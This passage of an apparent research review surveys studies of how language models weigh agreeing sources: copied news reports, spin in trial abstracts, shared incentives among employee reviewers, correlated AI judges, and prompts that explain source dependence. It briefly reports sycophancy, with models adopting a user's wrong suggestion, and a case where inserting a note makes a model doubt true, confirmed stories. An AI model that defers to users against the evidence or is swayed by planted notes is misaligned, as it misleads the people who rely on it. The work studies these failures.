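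However, the models saw only the transcript, not the price list or installation policy that showed the assurance to be false, and the scoring gave no credit for replying that the price was unknown. Balakavi didn't test the same transcripts without the assurance, and acknowledges that its causal role is unproven. Most budgets and timelines in the benchmark were fine, so a model that ignored the salesperson and assumed each deal was typical would have accepted the same 31. Balakavi also didn't try a prompt that pointed out the salesperson's incentive, which would be the most useful comparison for the employee reviews.

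When given the company's records, GPT-4o-mini found more of the real failures but also flagged many that didn't exist, and the number of tasks it got exactly right fell from 41 to 18. GPT-4o correctly passed 15 of 20 sound deals from the transcript alone, but only 6 of 20 with the records.

In Balakavi's remedy, called extract-then-compute, the model extracts facts and ordinary code applies the rules. Suppose a customer with $4,000 to spend wants nine units within a day. The model extracts those figures. The code looks up the unit price of $599.99 and calculates that the order costs about $5,400. It also checks the installation time, which is three days for orders of five or more units, so the deal fails on both budget and timeline, whatever the salesperson promised. With this method, GPT-4o-mini got 85 of the 100 tasks exactly right, and the seven models caught between 81% and 90% of the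 31 false assurances.

The code helps newer models less. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 30 of the 31 false assurances from the transcripts. But when it had the price list and answered a separate question about each of the four factors, it got 76 of 100 tasks exactly right on its own, compared with 80 when code did the calculations. This suggests that missing information explains much of its failure on the transcripts. Balakavi works for a company that sells software built this way, though the paper reports the small gains on newer models as openly as the large gains on older ones.

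Extract-then-compute also needs an exact rule. Balakavi predicted at least 85% accuracy on a second task, auditing price quotes, but found no rule that got more than about 68% right, because identical quotes had different official answers. No exact rule determines whether a company is a good employer. Code could check a review's claim about pay against a salary table, but it couldn't determine how many employees had kept quiet about unpaid overtime.

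### Noticing a problem without using it

In several experiments, models identify a fact about a source when asked but don't use it in their judgments. The same could happen with incentives, so an assistant may be able to explain why employees praise their employer and still give the praise full weight.

The clearest example comes from medicine, where authors often describe disappointing trials in flattering terms, a practice known as spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no significant benefit on the trial's main measure. One original abstract concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while a version rewritten without spin stated that it was not more effective.

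On average, 22 models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. But when the models rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10, spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for clinicians and researchers. Spin affected even the best detectors' ratings more than the experts'. The abstracts rewritten without spin sometimes included extra disappointing results, so a small difference in ratings is reasonable, but the experts read the same pairs, so those results don't explain why the models' ratings changed more.

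When a model was asked to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the effect fell to 1.14 points. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin reduced the effect less, to 1.94 points. On a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, telling the model helped more than asking it. Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o write the spin-free versions of those abstracts, and spin had a smaller effect in that set to begin with. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less easily swayed.

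Models show a weaker form of the gap when they judge news outlets. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a particular answer. The 132 sites varied in reliability and popularity. Models should have changed their answers more for reliable sites, but the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was only about 0.03. The correlation with popularity was about 0.07. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were better at moving towards true answers but no better at favouring reliable sites.

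Part of the reason is that models are poor at judging which sites are reliable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the real scores. The models' changes of answer then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they used the ratings to some extent, but far from fully. Across the whole experiment, models kept their original answer in nearly half of trials, which left less room for the source to affect the results. Reliability also differs from incentive, since a careless outlet may have no motive to mislead.

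*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) states the source's reliability, so the models don't need to know anything else about the source. A Gemma model and a Qwen model see which of four options a predictor picked on a multiple-choice question. They are told that the predictor is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally likely to name an option whether that option is right or wrong. Both models still shifted substantially towards the predicted option, even when the stated reliability was 0% and the option was therefore certainly wrong. A stated reliability of 1% moved them more than 5% did.

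In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) looked for the gap when a model has to combine several sources. In one of their scenarios, colleagues in a group chat disagree about what share of its customers a company keeps. An analyst reports 75%, based on 2,400 accounts, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, which is impossible with so few accounts. When asked to review the claim alone, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time. In the group chat, it questioned the figure in its written reasoning only 15% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it still endorsed the analyst.

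Across six models and three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. The experiment also varied whether sources had a declared stake, such as an analyst who had originally found the deal, but its main results average across sources with and without one.

This can happen in at least two ways. A model may not check the numbers when combining sources, or it may identify the problem but not adjust its answer. Pradhan and Goley found signs of both. In two open models, a classifier reading the internal activations could tell valid from impossible statistics when the claim stood alone, but did little better than chance when the claim was part of the group chat. In other cases, the flaw appeared in the model's reasoning but was not reflected in its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described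 one margin as suspiciously tight but still gave the analyst significant weight.

A general instruction to think critically made little difference. An instruction to check the statistics reduced trust in valid figures as well as impossible ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. That label seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 1 means adopting the analyst's figure, its reliance on the analyst fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the two drops were similar, at 0.19 and 0.15.

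### From one reviewer to forty

None of these experiments shows what a model does with a group of sources that share an incentive. A model could pass every single-source test and still misjudge the review page. It might discount each of ten reviews correctly but then multiply the likelihood ratios, as if the reviewers were under separate pressures. In the two-state model, that mistake gives a combined likelihood ratio of about 640 instead of 1.43.

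A model could also do better with many sources than with one. It might miss the motive behind a single review but notice it on a page with no negative reviews. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of agreeing sources while keeping the incentive the same, and compare sources that share an incentive with sources that have separate ones.

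## Do people and models treat agreeing reports as independent?

An assistant that counts ten linked reviews as ten separate pieces of evidence makes a mistake that people also make, which economists call correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate an unknown number from the readings of four imprecise computers. Some participants saw the first computer's reading and three reports, each averaging that reading with a different computer's. Suppose the first reading is 120 and the other three are all 80. The participant sees 120, 100, 100 and 100, which average 105. The right answer is 90, which the participant can get by working out the four original readings and averaging them.

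The reports in this study were dependent because they shared data. Many participants averaged the reports, although others corrected for the overlap. Most could do the arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the original readings changed their estimates substantially.

News reports that agree often all quote the same expert. This is a form of copying, since the later reports only repeat what one person said. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave people articles that supported a claim, such as that a new tax policy would help the economy. The articles either each cited a different expert or all cited the same one. Across four experiments, people were equally confident in the claim in both cases.

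People are better at discounting a repeated source when they see more repetition. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed 132 people ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, each from a different news outlet. After four posts, confidence had risen by a similar amount whether the posts cited one expert or several. After that, it kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment with 146 people, using posts against the crops, had similar results.

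These results probably overstate how well the average reader does, because the researchers excluded 35 people who failed checks on what they had seen, including whether they remembered one expert or several. In an earlier experiment that Connor Desai and colleagues describe, only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to several experts than to one repeated expert. Some people in such studies also infer that an expert whom everyone cites must be especially credible, which is sometimes reasonable.

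People also adjust their beliefs when they are told that sources share a background. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, told participants that three economists were each completely certain that the stock market would crash within six months. Participants then learned that all three had attended the same school and followed the same economic theories. Their belief in a crash fell, and it fell further if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment, participants didn't know whether the school was good or bad. Belief still fell when the economists had attended the same school, but not when they had attended different ones.

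The study compared only the direction of these changes with a rational model, not the size, so people may still have adjusted too little. They were also told of the link in a sentence just before the question, and few real readers are. Madsen and colleagues mention economists who work for the same company as another case where belief should fall, but they tested only schools. None of these experiments gave the sources a shared incentive.

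### Three reprints of one story

The news study by Metales and colleagues tested whether language models treat copied reports as confirmation. The claims were about invented people, for example that Ta Tasken was born in Lima, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each report came from a different invented outlet. Two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, and two larger ones from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to judge each claim "true" or "false". The table shows how many of 80 false claims they accepted.

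| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1% of these claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so accepting a false claim was not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. The mistake was accepting more claims after three copies of a report than after one. Llama 3.2 changed its judgment from false to true on 52 of the 80 claims and never changed in the other direction. phi4 changed from false to true on 55. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already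 accepted nearly every claim after one report.

Forcing a choice between "true" and "false" does not explain the effect. When the judges could also answer "unsure", phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%.

The names of the outlets mattered as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims, so its answers had apparently depended on the number of different outlets. phi4 still accepted 62% of the false claims, about three times as many as after one report.

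Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. The two-state model, in which long runs of agreement become suspicious, could explain this, but there are simpler explanations. Llama 3.2 accepted only 40% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, so a longer prompt alone may have lowered its acceptance. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections. Leaving those out raises its acceptance rate for ten copies from 50% to 61%, still well below 90%.

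Another test offers a better hint of suspicion. When the three identical reports supposedly came from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differently worded reports from the same agencies caused no such drop. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival agencies may look suspicious, but they didn't test that explanation.

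### When the model learns that the copies share a source

A judge that learns that three reports are reprints of one story should return to the confidence it had after one report. None of the four models clearly did. The note identifying the reprints made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79% of the claims with three copies and 20% with ten, although the evidence in both cases was one story.

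Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, discounted the reports too much. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report but rejected all of them after reading the note, including the true ones. The over-discounting was less extreme than it appears. When the model could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with a single report. So when it had to choose between "true" and "false", it seems to have answered "false" mostly because it lacked enough evidence.

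The researchers also tried a table that listed the same wire-story number beside each report and gave no instruction. Acceptance was 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, so Flash and Llama responded more to the table than to the note. phi4 responded to neither.

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed notes about the reports only when they gave it a reason to doubt. A note that falsely described copied reports as independent did not raise its acceptance. But a note that described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut its acceptance from 100% to 36%. Anyone able to add such a note could make the model doubt a true story that several outlets had confirmed.

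### Coordinated sources that do not copy

Metales and colleagues then studied what happens when a model trains on such claims. Reports arrived over 30 simulated days, three claims in ten were false, and a small model trained on whatever the judge accepted. The small model absorbed 86% of the accepted lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim once, so whether the judge accepted a claim mattered much more than how often the claim appeared.

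In a later test, the researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran their copy detectors on the articles. They compared several rules for accepting a claim. In the table, "separate reports" are those that the detectors did not link as copies.

| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims accepted | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Coordinated lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 sees every report | 51% | 57% | 67% | 62% |
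| phi4 sees one report per group of copies | 49% | 9% | 14% | 61% |
| Accept after two separate reports, with no judge | 50% | 1% | 10% | 99% |
| Two separate reports and a simulated judge that is right 90% of the time | 44% | 0% | 2% | 12% |

The result for copied lies is partly circular, because the same detector first found the copies and later removed them. The result for reworded lies doesn't have this problem. Removing copies had a larger downside for Llama 3.2, which accepted 10 percentage points fewer true claims, probably because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

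The last column matters most for the forty reviews. As in the simulation, removing copies did nothing to stop lies that two outlets had coordinated. Requiring two separate reports made things worse. It let in nearly every coordinated lie but only half of the true claims, because many true claims had just one source. The only rule that stopped most coordinated lies relied on a judge that the researchers had programmed to give the right answer nine times in ten.

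The real judges could not have noticed the coordination because they saw only each outlet's name and the sentence stating the claim. With only that information, a perfect reasoner would have accepted the coordinated lies too. Metales and colleagues say better defences would need information from outside the articles, such as who owns each outlet and when it published.

An assistant reading employee reviews already has something like the ownership record, because it knows that every reviewer works for the same company. But the coordinated outlets always agreed on a lie, whereas frightened employees praise good employers as well as bad ones. An assistant that learned to reject all coordinated claims would therefore reject some true ones.

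### Two papers from one trial

In medical research, several papers often report data from the same clinical trial. A later paper can add useful detail, but it isn't a second trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models keep track of which papers report a new trial and which report an earlier one again.

In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces how often people get migraines. The model first read the main results of a trial called STRIVE. In one task, it then saw a later analysis of STRIVE and the results of a separate trial, ARISE, and had to pick the independent one. In the other, it saw only one new paper and had to assess the combined evidence, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration. The two tasks ran in separate conversations, so the model couldn't consult its earlier answer.

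GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten attempts, but when it assessed the combined evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same inconsistency in some cases. Gemma and Llama models picked the independent trial only half the time, as they would by always choosing the paper in the same position.

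This is another recognition-use gap, but picking the more independent of two papers is easier than noticing, without a comparison, that a new paper comes from an old trial. The repeated attempts also used identical inputs, so the GPT-5.5 result rests on three medical cases rather than fifteen. In two later cases, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four of five attempts, and stopped when told to group papers by trial.

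Krishna and colleagues counted the label "independent corroboration" as the error, rather than a rise in confidence, because a second paper from the same trial can reasonably change a reader's confidence a little. A doctor who relied on the label would believe that two trials supported the drug when only one had. The experiment doesn't show how much more strongly GPT-5.5 believed the claim.

### Why a second report can add too little

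Language models sometimes give a second report less weight than it deserves, for reasons unrelated to whether the sources are linked. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gave open models problems along with a suggested answer from a tool or a user. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. The paper measured how far each suggestion shifted the model's log-odds towards the suggested answer.

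When two different messages suggested the same answer, the second always added less than it would have on its own. Suppose each message alone shifts the log-odds by 10 units. A rational reader would shift by 20 if the messages were independent, but the nine models tested would shift by only about 13 to 16.

The models give their existing beliefs only 20% to 65% of the weight that a rational reader would. By the time a second message arrives, the first is part of those beliefs, so the models discount it too. They would do the same with two independent experts. An experiment that found a model adding up reports cautiously would therefore not show that it understood how the sources were connected.

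However, when the same tool message appeared twice, the models largely ignored the repeat. This fits Llama 3.2's response to three copies from one outlet, and suggests that some models can disregard an exact repeat but not the same report under a new name.

Kawada and Kellis also found that a wrong suggestion is more persuasive when it matches a mistake the model tends to make anyway. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers of similar size. Two AI agents with similar training could therefore reinforce each other's mistakes without either copying the other.

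Being able to check an answer did little to stop models from adopting a wrong one. In one set of logic puzzles, a solution had to satisfy a long list of conditions. Of 12 models, 11 rejected at least 90% of faulty solutions when asked to check them and given room to work through them. But when the models had to solve the puzzle and someone suggested a faulty solution, all 12 adopted it at least 93% of the time. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution when checking, then adopted all of them when solving. Most models wrote very little before answering the study's science problems. Gemma 4 31B adopted fewer wrong suggestions on those problems when it wrote out more of its working, so models that routinely reason at length may do better.

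### Unanimous groups and expert labels

A prompt may include the fact that several people agree but no information about how they are connected. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts", along with the group's unanimous answer. The group consisted of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. Its answer was right half the time, at random.

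The tested models followed larger groups more often, but calling a group's members experts had more effect than making the group larger. On reading questions, the tested models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts had supposedly given it, and 16% when nine language models had. They got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without any group, so agreement among language models had little effect. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% for experts and 38.7% for language models, but the tested models also disagreed with the reference answers more often on these questions without any group.

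The models may have been reasonable to follow the nine experts, since they had no way to know that the experts' answers were random, and nine experts who agree are usually right. The size of the shift is what matters. When the experts were wrong on a reading question, their agreement multiplied Llama 3.3 70B's odds in favour of their answer by about 2,900 on average. Nine independent experts would justify a shift that large if each one's answer had a likelihood ratio of only 2.4.

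If the experts might be under the same pressure, the same shift is much harder to defend. In the two-state model, the chance that all nine were under pressure would have to be less than one in 2,900. An assistant could hardly assume so low a chance for nine consultants paid by the same drug company. Bajaj and Tiganj did not describe any connection between the experts, so we can't tell from their results whether the models would have allowed for one.

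Newer models also give more weight to sources that look credible. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions that came with a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or several independent sources that agreed, than when it was only the user's belief. The prompt stated that the agreeing sources were independent, and the study had no matching condition with dependent sources.

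A model that resists a misleading consensus may resist all suggestions, including correct ones. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Instructions meant to make models less deferential to users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources. A fair test of whether a model discounts linked sources therefore has to include independent sources that the model should believe.

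### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers face this problem when they ask several language models to judge which of two answers is better and treat agreement as confirmation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often such judges are wrong about the same cases. The ten main judges were five small open models, each with two prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of sources.

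Stronger judges were more accurate but more alike in their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the reference answers about 92% of the time on one benchmark, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

Mistakes in the reference answers could account for some of this, because three good judges would all appear to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and each judge independently errs 3% of the time. Each judge would then agree with the reference answers about 92% of the time, and the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.59. The benchmark may have fewer wrong answers than that, but when judges are this accurate, even a few raise the correlation substantially.

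The effective number is also of little use for assessing any particular verdict. Hossain and colleagues apply the figure of 3.5 to both unanimous and split verdicts, which has the same weakness as applying it to unanimous reviews. They found that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can make the majority less reliable even as the average correlation falls. Greater independence doesn't guarantee better decisions. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies.

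The cause of the shared errors is unknown. Strong models from different companies had errors about as similar as those of three Gemini models, so a common developer isn't the main reason. The models may share training data, or their developers may reward them for similar answers during training, which would be a kind of shared incentive. Hossain and colleagues tested part of the second idea by training three small open models to give answers that people prefer. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence that such training alone doesn't explain the shared errors, but briefly adjusting three small models is very different from the months of training behind a leading one.

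## Does telling a model how its sources are connected help?

If a model overlooks the connections between its sources, one can point them out in the prompt. The attempts described so far had mixed results. A reminder about incentives helped only slightly with the YouTube advertisements, and two of the four judges tested by Metales and colleagues ignored notes about shared sources, but Krishna and colleagues succeeded by telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial.

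Part of the difficulty is that knowing about a connection doesn't tell a model how much to discount for it.

### Knowing which source is better without acting on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios, with all the relevant facts about the sources in the prompt. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, the other in only four. The researchers asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which cabinet the evidence supported. Then they swapped the two track records and changed nothing else. A model that relies on track records should then choose the other cabinet.

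In the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better observer at least 99% of the time, but after the swap, GPT-6 Sol always switched its answer and Qwen3.8-27B never did. The swap changed Grok 4.3's choices by 73 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6, although all three identified the better observer almost every time. Some of these models clearly recognized the better observer without consistently using that information to choose an answer.

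Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the reports in a scenario came from separate observations or a single shared one. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's and Qwen3.8-27B's by less than 1. Track records had a large effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices but little effect on GPT-5.4's.

A small response may not be a mistake. The disputed scenarios had no official right answer, so the study shows what influences a model but not whether the influence is appropriate. Some of the sources had been right only half the time, and even two independent reports from such sources are worth as little as one. GPT-6 Sol's choices in these scenarios also followed track records almost completely, which left little room for anything else to affect them. In a simpler comparison, where two speakers passed on either the same observation or separate ones, independence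 changed its choices by 42 points.

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

The researchers then tested three Qwen models with text added just before the question. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, and another put the same facts in a structured record arranged by source. A third version added a general rule to the record, telling the model to consider each source's history, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events, and not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent corroboration. For comparison, the researchers also added irrelevant text of about the same length.

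The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices shifted when the track records were swapped, and when two speakers passed on separate observations instead of the same one.

| Model and what changed | Original prompt | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Structured record | Record and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, track records | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, track records | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
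| Qwen3.6-27B, track records | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, independence | 35.0 | 30.0 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, independence | 59.4 | 65.6 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, independence | 28.6 | 42.6 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 44.8 |

Restating facts already in the prompt made the two larger models rely more on track records, and the rule had an even larger effect. Putting the facts in a structured record made little further difference. The smallest model almost ignored track records whatever the researchers added.

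Restating the facts made all three models respond less to whether the sources were independent, by 14 to 21 points. The rule produced the largest response, but irrelevant text raised Qwen3.6-27B's response from 28.6 to 42.6, close to the 44.8 it reached with the rule. For that model, much of the improvement may have come from having more text before the question. The evidence for the rule is stronger in the more complex scenarios, where independence changed the three models' choices by 24 to 31 points with the rule and by 7 to 21 with irrelevant text.

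The rule didn't specify how much to discount connected reports, so a model could follow it by counting three reports from one source as one or as two.

### Two sources with three reports each

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, tests a more precise instruction on problems that have an exact answer. Each problem has a hidden state, either 0 or 1, and the model must give the probability that it is 1. Each of two sources takes its own reading of the state, which may be wrong, and issues three reports of that reading, any of which may be garbled. In every problem, a single report has a 65% chance of being right.

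The researchers varied how strongly the errors in one source's three reports were correlated. At a correlation of 0, the source always reads the state correctly and each report has an independent 35% chance of being garbled, so the three reports are as good as three from independent sources. At a correlation of 1, the source misreads the state 35% of the time and no report is garbled, so the second and third reports only repeat the first. The other two levels, 0.3 and 0.6, mix both kinds of error.

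The prompt includes all of these figures and the prior, so the correct probability follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose the prior is 50% and all six reports are 1.

| Correlation within a source | What three agreeing reports are worth | Correct probability | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 83% | 78% |
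| 1 | 1 | 78% | 78% |

The instruction was to count only each source's earliest report and ignore the source's later reports, which stayed in the prompt. This gives the right answer only when the later reports merely repeat the first, as the last column shows.

To find out whether the instruction helped, the researchers gave each model the same problem with and without it. They measured each answer's squared distance from the correct probability. The paired gain is the average reduction in that distance:

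$$\text{paired gain} = \text{average of } \left[(q_{\text{without}} - b)^2 - (q_{\text{with}} - b)^2\right]$$

Here *b* is the correct probability and the two *q*s are the model's answers without and with the instruction. The gain is positive when the instruction moves the model's answer closer to *b*. If a model gives the correct answer of 98% in the example above without the instruction, then follows the instruction and answers 78%, the gain is about −0.04.

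### Why obeying the instruction made strong models worse

The table shows the paired gains of four models over 2,976 problems.

| Correlation within a source | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.044 | −0.044 | −0.030 | +0.014 |
| 0.3 | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| 0.6 | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.010 | +0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.030 | +0.003 |

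Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. With it, they always followed the instruction, replacing a correct calculation with a cruder one. When the correlation is 0, even perfect probabilities have an average squared error of 0.133 against the true state, because the reports are unreliable. Following the instruction added about a third to that error.

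GPT-6 Luna gained because it had done so badly before, often just repeating the prior as if it had read no reports. With the instruction, its average squared distance from the correct answer fell from 0.079 to 0.065 at a correlation of 0, still worse than the two strong models' 0.044 when they followed the instruction. Its gains at the other three correlation levels were too small to distinguish from zero. Luna hardly followed the instruction. Its answer matched the prescribed one in 165 of 744 problems, and in 164 of those the prescribed answer was the prior.

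Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounts, which is the error such an instruction is meant to correct. When a source's three reports simply repeated one another, Haiku gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one, and the instruction corrected nearly all of the error. But when the reports erred independently, the same instruction made Haiku worse.

At a correlation of 0, the two models that followed instructions most closely lost the most, while the one that followed them least closely gained. A developer who checked only whether models followed instructions would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

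Some of the loss comes from counting each source once by its earliest report. For a model that follows the instruction exactly, taking the majority of each source's three reports instead would cut the error from 0.045 to 0.019 at a correlation of 0. Counting all six reports as independent is also a crude rule, but it is more accurate than using the earliest report at correlations of 0 and 0.3, and less accurate at 0.6 and 1.

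Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which explained that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but the largest gain was only 0.007.

In real use, nobody can give an assistant the exact correlation. In a smaller exploratory test, the researchers described the dependence in words, at one of four levels, instead of giving figures. Claude Opus 5.5 then matched the full calculation in 32% of problems and GPT-6.1 Sol in 44%, compared with 100% for both when they had the figures. An exact match is hard without the numbers, but the models still adjusted in the right direction. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.9 independent ones, close to the correct 1.7. A rough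 description of the dependence may therefore be enough for a strong model to discount reasonably.

### Grouping the reports by source

Another option is to leave out the instruction and arrange the reports so that the connections are easy to see. Shao and colleagues listed the six reports under source headings instead of in order of arrival, but the average gain was below 0.002 at every level of correlation. The two strong models had nothing to gain from the new layout, and Haiku did slightly worse with it at the middle levels.

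Layout matters more to small models. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four of them yes-or-no questions with 160 words of text in favour of one answer. Splitting text from a single document into four records raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging text from four separate documents into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The wording was identical each time, so the models' answers depended partly on the number of records.

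Four records also need more headings and labels than one, which could influence a model. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which every prompt was exactly the same length and had six record slots, some of them empty. The effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, though all 16 were still in the expected direction.

The results were less consistent for a simulated marketing campaign, which is closer to the case of paid reviewers. The researchers wrote four texts in different genres from one promotional brief for an invented product. Presenting the texts as four records instead of one increased support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 in the fourth, Mistral-7B. When the texts came from four independent origins, presenting them as four records increased Qwen3-8B's support by 41 points in one order and reduced it by 50 in the other. A developer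 could not rely on layout alone to make models like these give each source its proper weight.

Liu and colleagues also tested an instruction to count each source once, with labels showing which records shared a source. Without the instruction, the four models had chosen a passage's side 9 to 49 points more often when the passage appeared four times instead of once. The instruction reduced this increase by about 10 points for Mistral-7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B on one of the two sets of questions. Otherwise it made almost no difference or slightly strengthened the effect. Deleting the extra copies before the model reads them removes the whole effect, because the prompt then contains the passage only once.

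A developer has to know which reports belong together before deleting or grouping them. Standard methods for finding duplicates missed every group of texts written from the same promotional brief. A method that compares meanings found them all, but the researchers had built those texts from templates, so real campaigns may be harder to detect.

### Why forty employees shouldn't count as one voice

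Employee reviews are easy to group because they all concern the same employer, but it is less clear whether a group of them should count as one source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that grades search agents. The grader must trace each source back to where its evidence came from, counting several channels of one organisation as a single source and separate first-hand accounts of the same event as independent. Forty employees fit both descriptions, because they belong to one organisation and each writes from experience.

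These experiments tested shared sources, not shared incentives, so applying their results to employee reviews is an inference. The two-state model suggests that the same problem would arise in a worse form. An example uses the model's earlier figures, with a 20% chance that pressure is active, to compare two pages of ten reviews. The assistant starts at 50% for each company.

| Page | Correct probability of a good employer | Probability if the page counts as one favourable review |
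|---|---|---|
| Eight favourable reviews and two complaints | 99.5% | 66% |
| Ten favourable reviews | 59% | 66% |

Counting the employees as a single source discounts the mixed page far too much. The two complaints rule out pressure in this model, so the eight favourable reviews should be counted separately. Even if employees under pressure complained 2% of the time, the correct probability for that page would still be 98%. But the same rule discounts the unanimous page too little.

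That second error can't occur in the experiments on shared sources, because three agreeing reports there are always worth at least as much as one. When sources share a pressure, their agreeing reports can together be worth less than one report, so counting them once can still give them too much weight.

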